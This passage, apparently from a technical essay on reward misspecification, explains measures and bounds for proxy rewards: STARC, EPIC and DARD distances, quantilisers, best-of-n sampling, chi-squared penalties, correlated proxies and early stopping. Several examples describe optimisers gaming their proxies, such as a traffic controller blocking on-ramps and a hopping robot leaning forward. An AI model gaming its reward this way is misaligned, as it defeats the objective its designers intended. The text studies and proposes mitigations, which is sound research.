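They also ran a small experiment on a grid of 25 tiles, one of which had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. When four other tiles had a true reward of 0.9, a standard algorithm, Q-learning, averaged 0.924 in observed reward but only 0.009 in true reward. The randomising agent, with a threshold of 0.8, averaged 0.915 in observed reward and 0.765 in true reward. When only one tile had a true reward of 0.9, the randomising agent's average true reward fell to 0.049, but lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised it to 0.378.

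More information can solve the problem completely. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has nothing to check a corrupt reading against. But it might also be able to learn about that reward from other states. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worth anything. Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most q states distort what the agent learns, it can work out the true reward function as long as it can observe each state's reward either from a state known not to distort it or from more than 2q different states, since the majority of those must be right.

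## Reward functions compared by how they rank policies

An optimiser uses a reward function only to rank policies, so the raw distance between the proxy reward and the true reward is a poor predictor of how much value is lost. For example, if r is a reward function, 10r is far from r but ranks all policies the same way, while 0.01r and −0.01r are close together but rank them in opposite orders.

The bound of 2ε/(1−γ) on absolute regret holds even when the true reward is 0.01r and the optimised reward is −0.01r, which ranks policies in the opposite order. Suppose r lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99. The two rewards never differ by more than 0.02, so the regret is at most 4. But returns under 0.01r lie between 0 and 1, so the best and worst policies differ by at most 1. Optimising −0.01r selects the worst policy and loses that entire difference, which is small only because the returns under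 0.01r vary so little.

Skalse and colleagues therefore measure regret as a share of the attainable range. If an optimiser moves from policy π₁ to policy π₂, the normalised regret is

[J(π₁) − J(π₂)] / (max J − min J),

where the maximum and minimum run over all policies. They then look for a distance between reward functions that is small exactly when this share is small.

### Changes that leave the ranking intact

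Besides multiplication by a positive number, two less obvious changes to a reward function preserve its ranking of policies.

Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, a machine earns 2 per step when run slowly, or 3 when run fast with an even chance of breaking for good. If γ is 0.9, the broken state has a potential of 10 and the working state has a potential of 0, then shaping adds 9 to the reward for the step in which the machine breaks. It also subtracts 1 from the reward for every later step. Discounted to the moment of the breakdown, those subtractions add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, which exactly cancels the bonus.

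In general, the added terms cancel along any path except for the potential of the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. For the machine, the uniform bound with ε = 9 allows a loss of 180, but the actual loss is zero. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping in which all states have the same potential.

The other change redistributes reward across next states. If a machine run fast is equally likely to survive or break, a reward of 6 for surviving and 0 for breaking has the same average as a reward of 3 either way, and only the average affects the expected return. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value.

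Two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. Skalse and colleagues rely on this theorem, which two of them had proved earlier.

### The STARC distance

STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison", removes these differences before it measures anything. There are three steps.

1. Canonicalise: replace each reward function with a single representative of all the functions that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution.
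2. Normalise: divide the result by its overall size, for example the square root of the sum of its squares. (If the result is zero everywhere, leave it alone.)
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised functions.

One way to canonicalise is to fix any policy π and compute the value V(s) of following it from each state. The new reward for action a in state s is then

E[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s).

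The advantage of an action a under a policy π is how much better or worse it is to take a once and then follow π than to follow π throughout. The choice of how to measure size and distance is also open, so STARC is a family of measures.

The smallest interesting case has one state and three actions, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Shaping can only add a constant, and redistribution does nothing because there is only one next state. To canonicalise the rewards, we subtract their average, which gives 1, 0 and −1. We then divide by their size, √2, to get 0.71, 0 and −0.71. The distance between two reward functions treated this way is half the straight-line distance between their results, and it runs from 0 (same ranking) to 1 (opposite ranking).

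| Proxy rewards | Standardised | Distance | Share lost by the proxy's best action | Worst-case share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 15, 5 | 0.71, 0, −0.71 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2, 1.2, 0 | 0.66, 0.09, −0.75 | 0.06 | 0% | 10% |
| 2, 0, 1 | 0.71, −0.71, 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 75% |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| −0.02, −0.01, 0 | −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The last column covers every move that does not lower the proxy return, including moves that stop short of the proxy's best policy. For example, suppose the proxy rewards for three actions are 1, 2 and 0, and the agent starts by always taking the first action, which has the highest true reward. If it switches to an even mix of the second and third actions, its average proxy reward stays at 1, but its true reward falls from 2 to 0.5. This loss is 75 per cent of the range, more than the agent would lose by always taking the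 second action, which is the proxy's best policy.

The proxies 2, 0, 1 and 1, 2, 0 are at the same STARC distance from the true reward function, but an agent that optimises fully loses nothing with the first and loses half the range between the best and worst policies with the second. The distance reflects the whole ranking of policies, so it can't show whether the proxy's top policy is the best one.

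### Why nearly every proxy disagrees with the truth somewhere

The proxy 2, 1.2, 0 puts the three actions in the right order but is still a positive distance from the true rewards, because policies can mix actions. A policy that takes the first action 55 per cent of the time and the third otherwise has an average reward of 1.1 under both reward functions. Always taking the second action gives 1 under the true rewards and 1.2 under the proxy, so the two functions rank these two policies in opposite orders.

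Such disagreements are almost unavoidable. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Skalse and three other researchers, calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one while lowering it under the other. According to a theorem in the paper, a pair is unhackable only if the two functions rank all policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same return.

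The reason is geometric. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, where each weight is the discounted frequency of a transition. Policies can vary these frequencies continuously, so if two reward functions favour even slightly different directions of change, some small change raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. If the three pure actions were the only policies, the proxy 2, 1.2, 0 would never reverse the true reward function's ranking of any two.

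Requiring that a proxy never be hackable is therefore far too strict for any approximate proxy. It makes more sense to ask how much value can be lost when the proxy and the true reward function rank policies differently.

### How much a given distance can cost

Skalse and colleagues prove a bound in each direction. Let d be any STARC distance. For a given environment there is a constant K such that, for all reward functions r and r̂ and all policies with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁),

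J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ K · (max J − min J) · d(r, r̂).

There is also a positive constant k such that, for all r and r̂, some pair of policies with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁) has

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ k · (max J − min J) · d(r, r̂).

A small distance therefore guarantees a small normalised regret, and a large distance guarantees that some change of policy that does not lower the proxy reward substantially lowers the true reward. The two constants depend on the states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor, and on which member of the STARC family d is, but not on the reward functions.

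The proof of the upper bound reuses the argument for the 2ε bound. Standardising a reward function doesn't change how it ranks policies, so we can compare the standardised versions. If the distance between them is d, no single reward differs by more than a constant times d, so no policy's return differs by more than a larger constant times d. Changing policy without lowering the proxy return can therefore lower the true return by at most twice that amount. To convert this bound back from standardised units, we multiply it by the norm of the canonicalised true reward. That norm is at most a constant times the range of returns, because the range is also a norm on canonicalised rewards, and in a finite problem any two norms agree to within a constant factor.

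For the lower bound, Skalse and colleagues look for two policies with the same proxy return whose true returns differ as much as possible. The set of attainable transition frequencies contains a small ball within the dimensions that policies can vary. Moving across this ball in a direction that keeps the proxy return constant changes the true return by an amount that grows with the angle between the two reward functions.

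Skalse and colleagues conclude that STARC distances are unique "up to bilipschitz equivalence". If two distances both satisfy bounds of this kind, each is at most a constant times the other. The same pairs of reward functions are therefore at distance zero under both, and if one distance shrinks towards zero, so does the other. Skalse and colleagues describe this as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between reward functions.

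The constants matter, however. In the three-action problem K can be as low as 2.31, so a distance of 0.01 means a loss of at most 2.3 per cent of the range. But an agent might usually choose between rewards of 0.001 and 0, and one time in a million between rewards of 1 and 0, with a proxy that is right about the rare choice but swaps the rewards in the common one. If π picks actions at random, and size and distance are measured in a straight line as above, the rare choice dominates both standardised functions and the distance is only about 0.001. Yet an agent that optimises the proxy loses 99.9 per cent of the range, because the rare choice adds almost nothing to expected return. K must therefore be at least about 1,000 in this environment.

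Using the range of returns as the measure of size in both the second and third steps reduces K to 1. The distance is then the largest change in the gap between two policies' returns when one standardised reward function replaces the other, so no harmful move can lower the return by more than that. But computing the distance requires finding the best and worst policies for each reward function and for the difference between the two functions, which is harder than the optimisation the distance was meant to make unnecessary.

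### Performance in experiments

Skalse and colleagues tested more than 200 distances between reward functions on random Markov decision processes with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They generated pairs of random reward functions and interpolated between them so that some pairs would be similar, which gave 49,152 comparisons. For each pair, they found the optimal policy for each function, calculated its normalised regret under the other function, and averaged the two regrets. They then correlated each distance with this average.

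Straight-line distance between the raw rewards had a correlation of only 0.30. Normalising the rewards first raised it to 0.62. Canonicalising them as well, using the formula given above with random play as π, raised it to 0.856. Measuring size and distance by sums of absolute values instead of squares gave 0.873. Canonicalising without normalising did worse than using the raw rewards, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.17. The best distance, at 0.876, removed shaping but not redistribution, so it falls outside the STARC definition.

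These are averages over random environments, where an extreme case like the one-in-a-million choice would rarely occur. The experiment also shows that bilipschitz equivalent distances can differ greatly in practice, since the correlations for genuine STARC distances ranged from about 0.71 to 0.87.

In a second experiment, Skalse and colleagues estimated distances by sampling in Reacher, a simulated robot arm that must touch a target. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimated distance from the true reward function was 0.90 for a shaped version of it, 1.26 for one that also rewarded approaching a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the true function's negative. The order is right, but the shaped version should have scored 0 and the negative 2. Skalse and colleagues think the estimates for similar functions are too high because the method adds up absolute values, so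 noise never cancels out. Such estimates can help in choosing between candidate reward functions, but they are too inaccurate to use in the regret bound.

### EPIC and DARD

Two earlier distances work in a similar way. Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC replaces each reward with

r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)],

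where S, S′ and A are independent random draws from fixed distributions of states and actions. Any shaping term cancels out of this expression. The distance is √((1−ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two resulting functions, so shifts and positive scaling make no difference either. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists the same three invariances. Redistribution over next states is missing.

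Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues extended this to any change of policy that does not lower the proxy return, but argued that it is the wrong kind of guarantee because the bound is proportional to the size of the true reward function, which can be very large even when policies hardly differ in return.

Suppose that running the machine fast also adds 1,000 to both the true reward and the proxy if it survives, and subtracts 1,000 from both if it breaks. The two outcomes are equally likely, so this addition averages zero and changes no policy's expected return. But it is so much larger than the other rewards that the EPIC distance between the two functions is close to zero, even if the rest of the proxy is the exact negative of the rest of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that pairs like this exist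 in every environment. They also show that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two functions that rank all policies alike. This happens when both functions reward only one action in one state but divide that reward differently among the possible next states.

EPIC, on the other hand, requires no knowledge of how the environment behaves, and its bound holds with the same constant for every set of transition probabilities. A STARC distance holds for one environment only. For example, the earlier proxy gives a reward of 6 if the fast machine survives and 0 if it breaks, while the true reward is 3 either way. With even odds of a breakdown, the proxy's STARC distance from the true reward is zero. If an engineer then improves the machine so that it breaks one time in ten, the average proxy reward for running fast rises to 5.4. Running fast now has a proxy return of 28.4, above the 20 from running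 slowly, but its true return is 15.8, the lowest of any policy, so optimising the proxy loses the entire range of true returns.

Skalse and colleagues do not think the dependence is a serious limitation, because a developer can compute the distance using only samples of the transitions in the environment where the system will run. This is a good answer if the developer knows that environment in advance. If not, there is evidence for EPIC. Gleave and colleagues found that a learned reward function's EPIC distance from the true one predicted how well policies trained on it would do, even in unseen environments.

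Wulfe and colleagues proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). They objected that EPIC evaluates a learned reward function outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. EPIC pairs states at random, so many of the pairs are transitions that could never occur. DARD instead draws next states using the environment's transition probabilities, but like EPIC it standardises only for shaping, shifts and scale. The paper gives no regret bound. Skalse and colleagues add that impossible transitions can still affect DARD. In an environment that cycles through three states whatever the agent does, two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions can have a positive distance.

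In the random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for STARC with the same measures of size and distance. So in these tests, EPIC's missing guarantee made it only modestly worse at tracking regret.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Shaping and redistribution cause more trouble when the proxy is inferred from people's behaviour. This method, inverse reinforcement learning, depends on an assumed model of how people behave. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a STARC distance to examine how wrong the inferred rewards can be if that model is slightly wrong.

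A common model of human choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the value of the action and β sets how consistently the person chooses the better action. Suppose β is 1 and someone values one of two actions 0.01 more than the other. They pick it 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75 per cent of the time. The two reward functions are as far apart as possible because they rank the actions in opposite order, but an observer would need more than 100,000 choices to tell them apart with 95 per cent confidence.

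Skalse and Abate prove that, under any model in which behaviour varies continuously with rewards, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to an inferred reward function almost at the maximum distance from the true one. Excluding very small reward functions does not prevent this, because shaping can make a reward function arbitrarily large without affecting behaviour.

A slightly wrong discount factor is just as dangerous. Multiplying the machine's shaping terms by 1,000 gives a reward of 9,000 for a breakdown and a penalty of 1,000 for each later step. These still cancel for an agent with γ = 0.9, so an observer who assumes that value cannot rule out this reward function. With γ = 0.899, the discounted penalties total only about 8,901, so a breakdown brings a net gain of about 99. Running the machine slowly for ever is worth about 20, so the best policy is to break it as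 soon as possible.

Skalse and Abate show that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5 in any environment where actions affect what happens next. The same is true if the assumed transition probabilities are wrong, because redistribution can then hide large rewards, as shaping does when the discount factor is wrong. A wrong β does not distort the inferred ranking.

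These theorems concern what can be guaranteed, and the harmful reward functions in them may be ones that nobody would take seriously, such as one that gives 9,000 for breaking a machine that earns 2. Skalse and Abate accept that a restricted list of candidates might avoid the problem, provided the list still contains the true reward function. In their later, longer paper, they also note a more encouraging result from Chan and colleagues, who found in experiments that the error in the inferred reward fell as the model of behaviour improved.

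### When only the best option has to be right

An agent that always finds the proxy's best policy only needs the proxy to rank the truly best policy first. An agent that stops early also depends on the ranking lower down. Banerjee and Gopalan study when a badly wrong model still ranks the best policy first. In their example with true rewards of 20 and 18, the fitted model has large errors, but its STARC distance from the true reward is zero, because with two actions the distance depends only on their order.

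The model always ranks the two actions correctly because its rewards for them are 3θ and θ, and 3θ is larger whenever θ is positive. Fitting the first action's data alone gives θ = 20/3, fitting the second's alone gives θ = 18, and any least-squares fit to both lies between these values. The same holds whenever both true rewards are positive and the first is larger. If the true rewards were 18 and 20 instead, the learner would always choose the wrong action.

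Banerjee and Gopalan generalise this to any model that is linear in known features of the actions. Such a model can be fitted exactly to the true rewards of any minimal set of actions that determines its parameters. If every such fit ranks the truly best action first, so does every fit to any mixture of the actions. Under this condition, two standard learning algorithms have a total regret that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round goes to zero. Earlier worst-case results had shown that a model with an error of ρ can lead to a loss proportional to ρ in every round.

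The larger the gap between the best action and the others, the more noise in the data the learner can tolerate. But this gap depends on the true rewards, so anyone who could measure it directly would already know which action is best.

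## Proxies that are accurate only on average

Nobody can check a learned proxy at every option, so developers check it on a sample. Suppose someone draws 1,000 past proposals at random and finds that the funder's program scored every one correctly. The program could still be badly wrong about 0.3 per cent of proposals of the same kind, because a random sample of 1,000 would miss every such error about one time in twenty.

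A sample bounds the proxy's average error over the distribution it was drawn from, here the base policy π₀. But an optimiser may choose options that the base policy almost never produces.

### How selection magnifies an average error

The mean absolute error under an optimised policy π is

E_π|e| = Σ π(x)|e(x)| = Σ π₀(x) · [π(x)/π₀(x)] · |e(x)|.

The bracket is the density ratio. If it is at most M for every option, then

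E_π|e| ≤ M · E_π₀|e|.

A policy that makes no option more than four times as likely can therefore at most quadruple the mean absolute error.

Another bound uses the root-mean-square error, ε₂, which is the square root of the average squared error under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π|e| ≤ ε₂ · √(1 + χ²), where χ² = E_π[π(x)/π₀(x)] − 1.

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from π₀, which is the average of the density ratio π/π₀ under π, minus 1. Some papers define it as half this value. Both bounds assume that π only chooses options that π₀ sometimes chooses.

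If the funder's base policy picks each of the four proposals with probability ¼, the mean absolute error is 1.5 and ε₂ is about 1.77. A policy that always chooses the same proposal has a density ratio of 4 on that proposal, and 1 + χ² is also 4. The first bound on the error is therefore 4 × 1.5 = 6, and the second is √4 × 1.77, or about 3.5. The program picks B, where the actual error is 1, but the error on D is 3.

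Harder selection soon makes these bounds useless. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, ε₂ is 0.1, and the optimiser keeps only the highest-scoring one in 10,000 of the base policy's options. Then 1 + χ² is 10,000, its square root is 100, and the bound on the error is 10, which is ten times the range of utility. The error can be that large, because a proxy that overrates exactly those options by 10 and is right about all the others has a root-mean-square error of √(100/10,000) = 0.1.

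In general, the bound is ε₂/√q when the optimiser keeps the top fraction q of options. With ε₂ = 0.1, the bound reaches 1 when the optimiser keeps one option in 100. If it keeps one in 10,000, a bound of 0.1 requires ε₂ = 0.001.

### Good options also need accurate scores

So far the bounds cover only the options the optimiser moves to. Regret also depends on the options it passes over. Let π* be any policy that we want to compare with π. If π has at least as high a proxy return as π*, the argument for the 2ε bound gives

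J(π*) − J(π) ≤ E_π[e] − E_π*[e] ≤ ε₂√C(π) + ε₂√C(π*),

where C(π) = 1 + χ²(π‖π₀) is called the coverage coefficient. For a policy that always chooses one option, C is 1 divided by that option's probability under the base policy, so a low C means that the base policy covers π well.

Pessimistic scoring removes the first term. Suppose the optimiser knows ε₂ and gives each policy the cautious score Ĵ(π) − ε₂√C(π). By the error bound, this never exceeds the policy's true return. If π̂ is the policy with the highest cautious score, then

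J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − ε₂√C(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − ε₂√C(π*) ≥ J(π*) − 2ε₂√C(π*).

The loss relative to π* is therefore at most 2ε₂√C(π*), however far π̂ is from the base policy. The base policy has C = 1, so π̂ loses at most 2ε₂ relative to it. The loss relative to the best option is at most 8ε₂ if the base policy picks that option one time in 16, and at most 2,000ε₂ if it does so one time in a million.

No method can remove the dependence on C(π*). Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that for any algorithm there is a problem on which it loses at least ¼ε₂√C relative to some policy with a coverage coefficient of at most C. (C must be at least 16, and the loss has to fit within the range of utility.)

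Suppose every option scores 0.5, and every option is worth 0.5 except two, one worth 1 and the other 0. The base policy picks each of those two 1 per cent of the time. The root-mean-square error is only 0.07, but neither the scores nor the base policy distinguishes the best option from the worst. Swapping the values of the two would not change any algorithm's behaviour, so it must lose at least 0.5 on average in one of the two cases.

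### Quantilisers

The optimiser controls the density ratio, so capping that ratio is one way to keep these bounds useful. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed doing this with the quantiliser, which Everitt and colleagues later adapted to corrupt rewards. Her abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash.

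In her version, the agent keeps the highest-scoring fraction q of the base policy's probability and samples from it in the base policy's proportions. With q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q shrinks towards 0 it turns into a maximiser. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, so the expected value of any non-negative measure of harm grows by at most a factor of 1/q. For example, if human traders' plans cause a crash one time in a million, a quantiliser with q = 1 per cent causes one at most once in 10,000 times, even if crashes are very profitable and nobody knows which plans cause them.

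*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's two main theorems. If the proxy never underrates an option and its expected error under the base policy is at most k, the quantiliser's expected true utility is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q. The other theorem implies that no strategy has a better guarantee given only this information. In the worst case for any strategy, all the error falls on the option whose probability the strategy has raised most. If it has raised that probability by a factor of 1/q, its expected true utility is k/q below its expected proxy score. Among all strategies that raise no option's probability by more than this factor, the quantiliser has the highest expected proxy score.

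The cap also applies to excellent options. If the base policy finds a brilliant plan one time in a million, the quantiliser with q = 1 per cent finds it at most once in 10,000 tries. The designer also needs a base policy safe enough for k/q to be tolerable. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of their own environment, asks where such trusted distributions come from and how to estimate the expected error.

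Carey shows that the guarantee also depends on how far the proxy can underrate options. If it can underrate them by up to c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1−q)/q, which is 99c when q is 1 per cent. If there is no limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. This is because k limits the average signed error, so overrating and underrating can cancel. Suppose the base policy picks among 100 options equally often, and the proxy overrates one by 100 and underrates another by 100. The average error is zero, but a quantiliser with q = 1 per cent may well choose the overrated option every time. A limit on the mean absolute error would avoid this, because the bound that uses the largest density ratio would apply again.

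Carey also considers a proxy that never overrates by more than c but can underrate without limit. The quantiliser might then have discarded all the underrated options, so the best guarantee comes from either pure maximisation or pure imitation. (As printed, the theorem limits every strategy to the lower of these two guarantees, which contradicts the preceding theorem. The limit should be the higher one.)

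Carey tested quantilisers that learned from recorded human play in three simulated tasks. In one, the proxy was how far a hopping robot leaned forward, while the true score rewarded staying up and moving forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning achieved high proxy scores but low true scores in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better. The quantilisers also did substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping task, with q = 1 per cent, but they did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task in which the theorem's guarantee applied.

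### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a more common way to limit optimisation. The system draws n options from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It can keep an option only if at least one draw produces it, so the option's density ratio is at most n. C is therefore also at most n, and the expected error is at most ε₂√n.

Raising n increases this bound, but it also makes the sample more likely to contain a good option. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, ε₂ is 0.01, and the base policy produces the best option one time in 100. The regret is then at most the chance that no draw produces the best option, plus the error bound for the chosen option (0.01√n), plus the error bound for the best option (0.01√100 = 0.1).

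| n | Chance of missing the best option | Error bound for the chosen option | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

A system that draws only a few options will probably miss the best one, but drawing more gives it more chances to find an option that the proxy badly overrates.

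Huang and colleagues prove a similar bound for any comparison policy, using only its coverage coefficient. They show that with the best choice of n, the regret is proportional to ε₂^(2/3), apart from logarithms, and that no choice of n does better in the worst case. If ε₂ is 0.001, the regret is on the order of 0.01, compared with 0.001 for the cautious score. Best-of-n matches the cautious score's rate if the comparison policy's average and largest density ratios are both moderate.

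They also prove that for every n there is a problem on which best-of-n loses about ε₂√n. The problem can differ for each n, so the theorem doesn't imply that the loss on a given problem keeps growing as n increases. In practice, n is hard to choose because the best value differs between prompts and nobody knows it in advance.

### Chi-squared penalties

A penalty on the chi-squared divergence turns the cautious score into something a system can optimise. It maximises

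Ĵ(π) − (β/2) · χ²(π‖π₀).

For any β > 0, ε₂√C is at most (β/2)C + ε₂²/(2β). Substituting this into the argument for pessimistic scoring gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε₂√C(π*) + (β/2) · C(π*) + ε₂²/(2β).

The middle term grows if β is too large, because the optimiser stays too close to the base policy, and the last term grows if β is too small, because the optimiser relies too heavily on the proxy. Setting β = ε₂/√C(π*) gives 2ε₂√C(π*), as before.

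The policy that maximises this objective gives each option a density ratio of (û(x) − λ)/β if û(x) is above a threshold λ, and zero otherwise. The threshold λ is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, the funder would choose B 56 per cent of the time and A 44 per cent, and never C or D. The average true utility would be about 7.9, compared with 7 for always choosing B.

The ratio rises linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. The KL penalty also allows large increases in the probability of rare options. A policy that raises the probability of a one-in-a-million text to 1 per cent has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100. If ε₂ is 0.1, the proxy could overrate that text by 100, making the policy's expected error about 1.

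Huang and colleagues' algorithm applies this penalty without retraining the model. It draws responses from the base policy, estimates λ, and accepts each response with a probability proportional to its density ratio. Drawing more responses doesn't weaken the guarantee, because β alone sets the strength of the penalty. But the best β depends on ε₂ and C(π*), which developers usually don't know. Any method that only samples and scores responses needs at least around 1/ε₂ samples to achieve the best possible guarantee.

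They compared the algorithm with best-of-n on mathematics and chemistry questions, using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and four reward models. With the smallest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 responses made accuracy on primary-school mathematics 5.6 per cent lower than the base model's, while the new algorithm left it about the same. The new algorithm had the higher average in eight of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the new algorithm, because they picked the best β for each case but kept n fixed. They suspect that the differences were small because answers in these tests were either right or wrong. A policy that gives only right answers, in the same proportions as the base policy, has the same density ratio for all of them, and best-of-n is already close to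 optimal in that case.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) applies the same penalty during training, through a one-line change to Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a language model directly on people's choices between responses. Its guarantee likewise depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, not every policy that training might reach.

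### Correlated proxies

A designer may have no estimate of ε₂ but still believe that the proxy tracks the true reward in ordinary conditions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds a guarantee on this assumption. It requires the two rewards to have a correlation of r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and it defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leads to a lower true return than the base policy's. For example, when people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. In a traffic simulator, an optimiser controlled some of the cars and was set to maximise average speed. It used them to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

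The guarantee comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call the results z (true) and ẑ (proxy). Under the base policy, ẑ − rz has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². Its average under another policy is therefore at most √((1−r²)χ²), and rearranging gives

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1−r²)χ²)].

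Each gain is the difference from the base policy's average reward per step, in standard deviations. The χ² divergence here compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, with later steps discounted.

For the funder's four proposals, r is 0.86. Always choosing B has a χ² of 3, and the formula guarantees a gain in true utility of at least 0.86 over a random pick (the actual gain is 1.5). Tossing a coin between A and B has a lower proxy score, but its χ² is only 1 and its guaranteed gain is 1.65 (the actual gain is 2.5). Here, maximising the guarantee instead of the proxy would correctly favour the coin toss.

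The factor 1/r seems to imply that a worse proxy gives a better guarantee. It doesn't, because the proxy gain can never exceed √χ². At χ² = 1, the guaranteed gain is at most 0.63 standard deviations for r = 0.9 and 0.05 for r = 0.1. (The paper describes the bound as decreasing in r, but it increases.)

The guarantee is sometimes no help. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1 there is an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but the right-hand side is never positive. An optimiser that maximises the right-hand side there may stay with the base policy. The optimised policy also can't do anything that the base policy never does, however good that might be.

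When a policy makes decisions over time, it matters that χ² compares visit frequencies instead of action probabilities. Suppose the base policy has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a machine at each step, and the new policy has a 2 per cent chance. With γ = 0.99, the share of discounted time in which the machine is broken rises from 50 to 66 per cent. The chi-squared divergence between the visit frequencies is about 0.11, but the divergence between the action probabilities, averaged over time, is only about 0.003. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement over the base policy, however one scales them. For language models that produce a single response, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

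Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. In a simulation of insulin treatment, where the proxy prioritised reducing the cost of insulin, the base policy had a true return of −72.6 (in thousands). Optimising the proxy without a penalty reduced it to −599. A KL penalty on action probabilities gave −73.4, and a chi-squared penalty on visits gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. In a pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on visits gave the best result, so whether the penalty compares actions or visits may matter more than which divergence it uses. These figures all use the penalty strength that gave the highest true return, which a designer couldn't identify without access to the true reward.

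### Stopping early

Another approach is to optimise the proxy directly but stop before further optimisation could lower the true return. This requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward function, treated as directions in the space of visit frequencies. A policy's return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a small policy change raises the true return if its direction is less than 90° from the true reward. If the true reward could be anything within θ of the proxy, a change is certain to help only if its direction is less than 90° − θ from the proxy. The optimiser should stop when the best available change no longer meets this condition.

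In an example with three actions, the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and the proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 0. After each set of rewards has its average subtracted, the angle between the two is 60°, so only changes within 30° of the proxy are safe. The optimiser starts with all three actions equally likely and moves probability from the third action to the second, which is the direction of the proxy. When the third action's probability reaches zero, the true return has risen from 1 to 1.33. The only way to raise the proxy further is to move probability from the first action to the second, but that direction is 60° from the proxy, so the optimiser stops. If it had continued, the true return would have fallen back to 1.

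Stopping early can also lose reward when the proxy is good. If the true rewards had been 1, 2 and 0 after all, the optimiser would have stopped at a return of 1.67 instead of 2. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures this loss in simulated environments. Early stopping prevented the true reward from falling in every test, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

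## Proxies that leave out part of what matters

A proxy can capture some components of value exactly and omit others, usually because those are hard to measure. A university department, for example, can count its publications more easily than it can judge how significant or original they are.

Suppose a relief agency has 10 lorries to send to a camp, each carrying either food or water. Everyone there needs both, so the true utility of x lorries of food and y of water is xy. The best plan sends five of each, for a utility of 25. The proxy counts only food. At the start, the agency sends two lorries of each and leaves the other six idle.

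| Food x | Water y | Proxy û = x | True utility u = xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The optimiser can at first use idle lorries to add food without reducing the water, so true utility rises. Once every lorry is in use, it can add food only by removing water. Because the proxy leaves out water, the optimiser continues until none is left and true utility is zero, the worst possible result.

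### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

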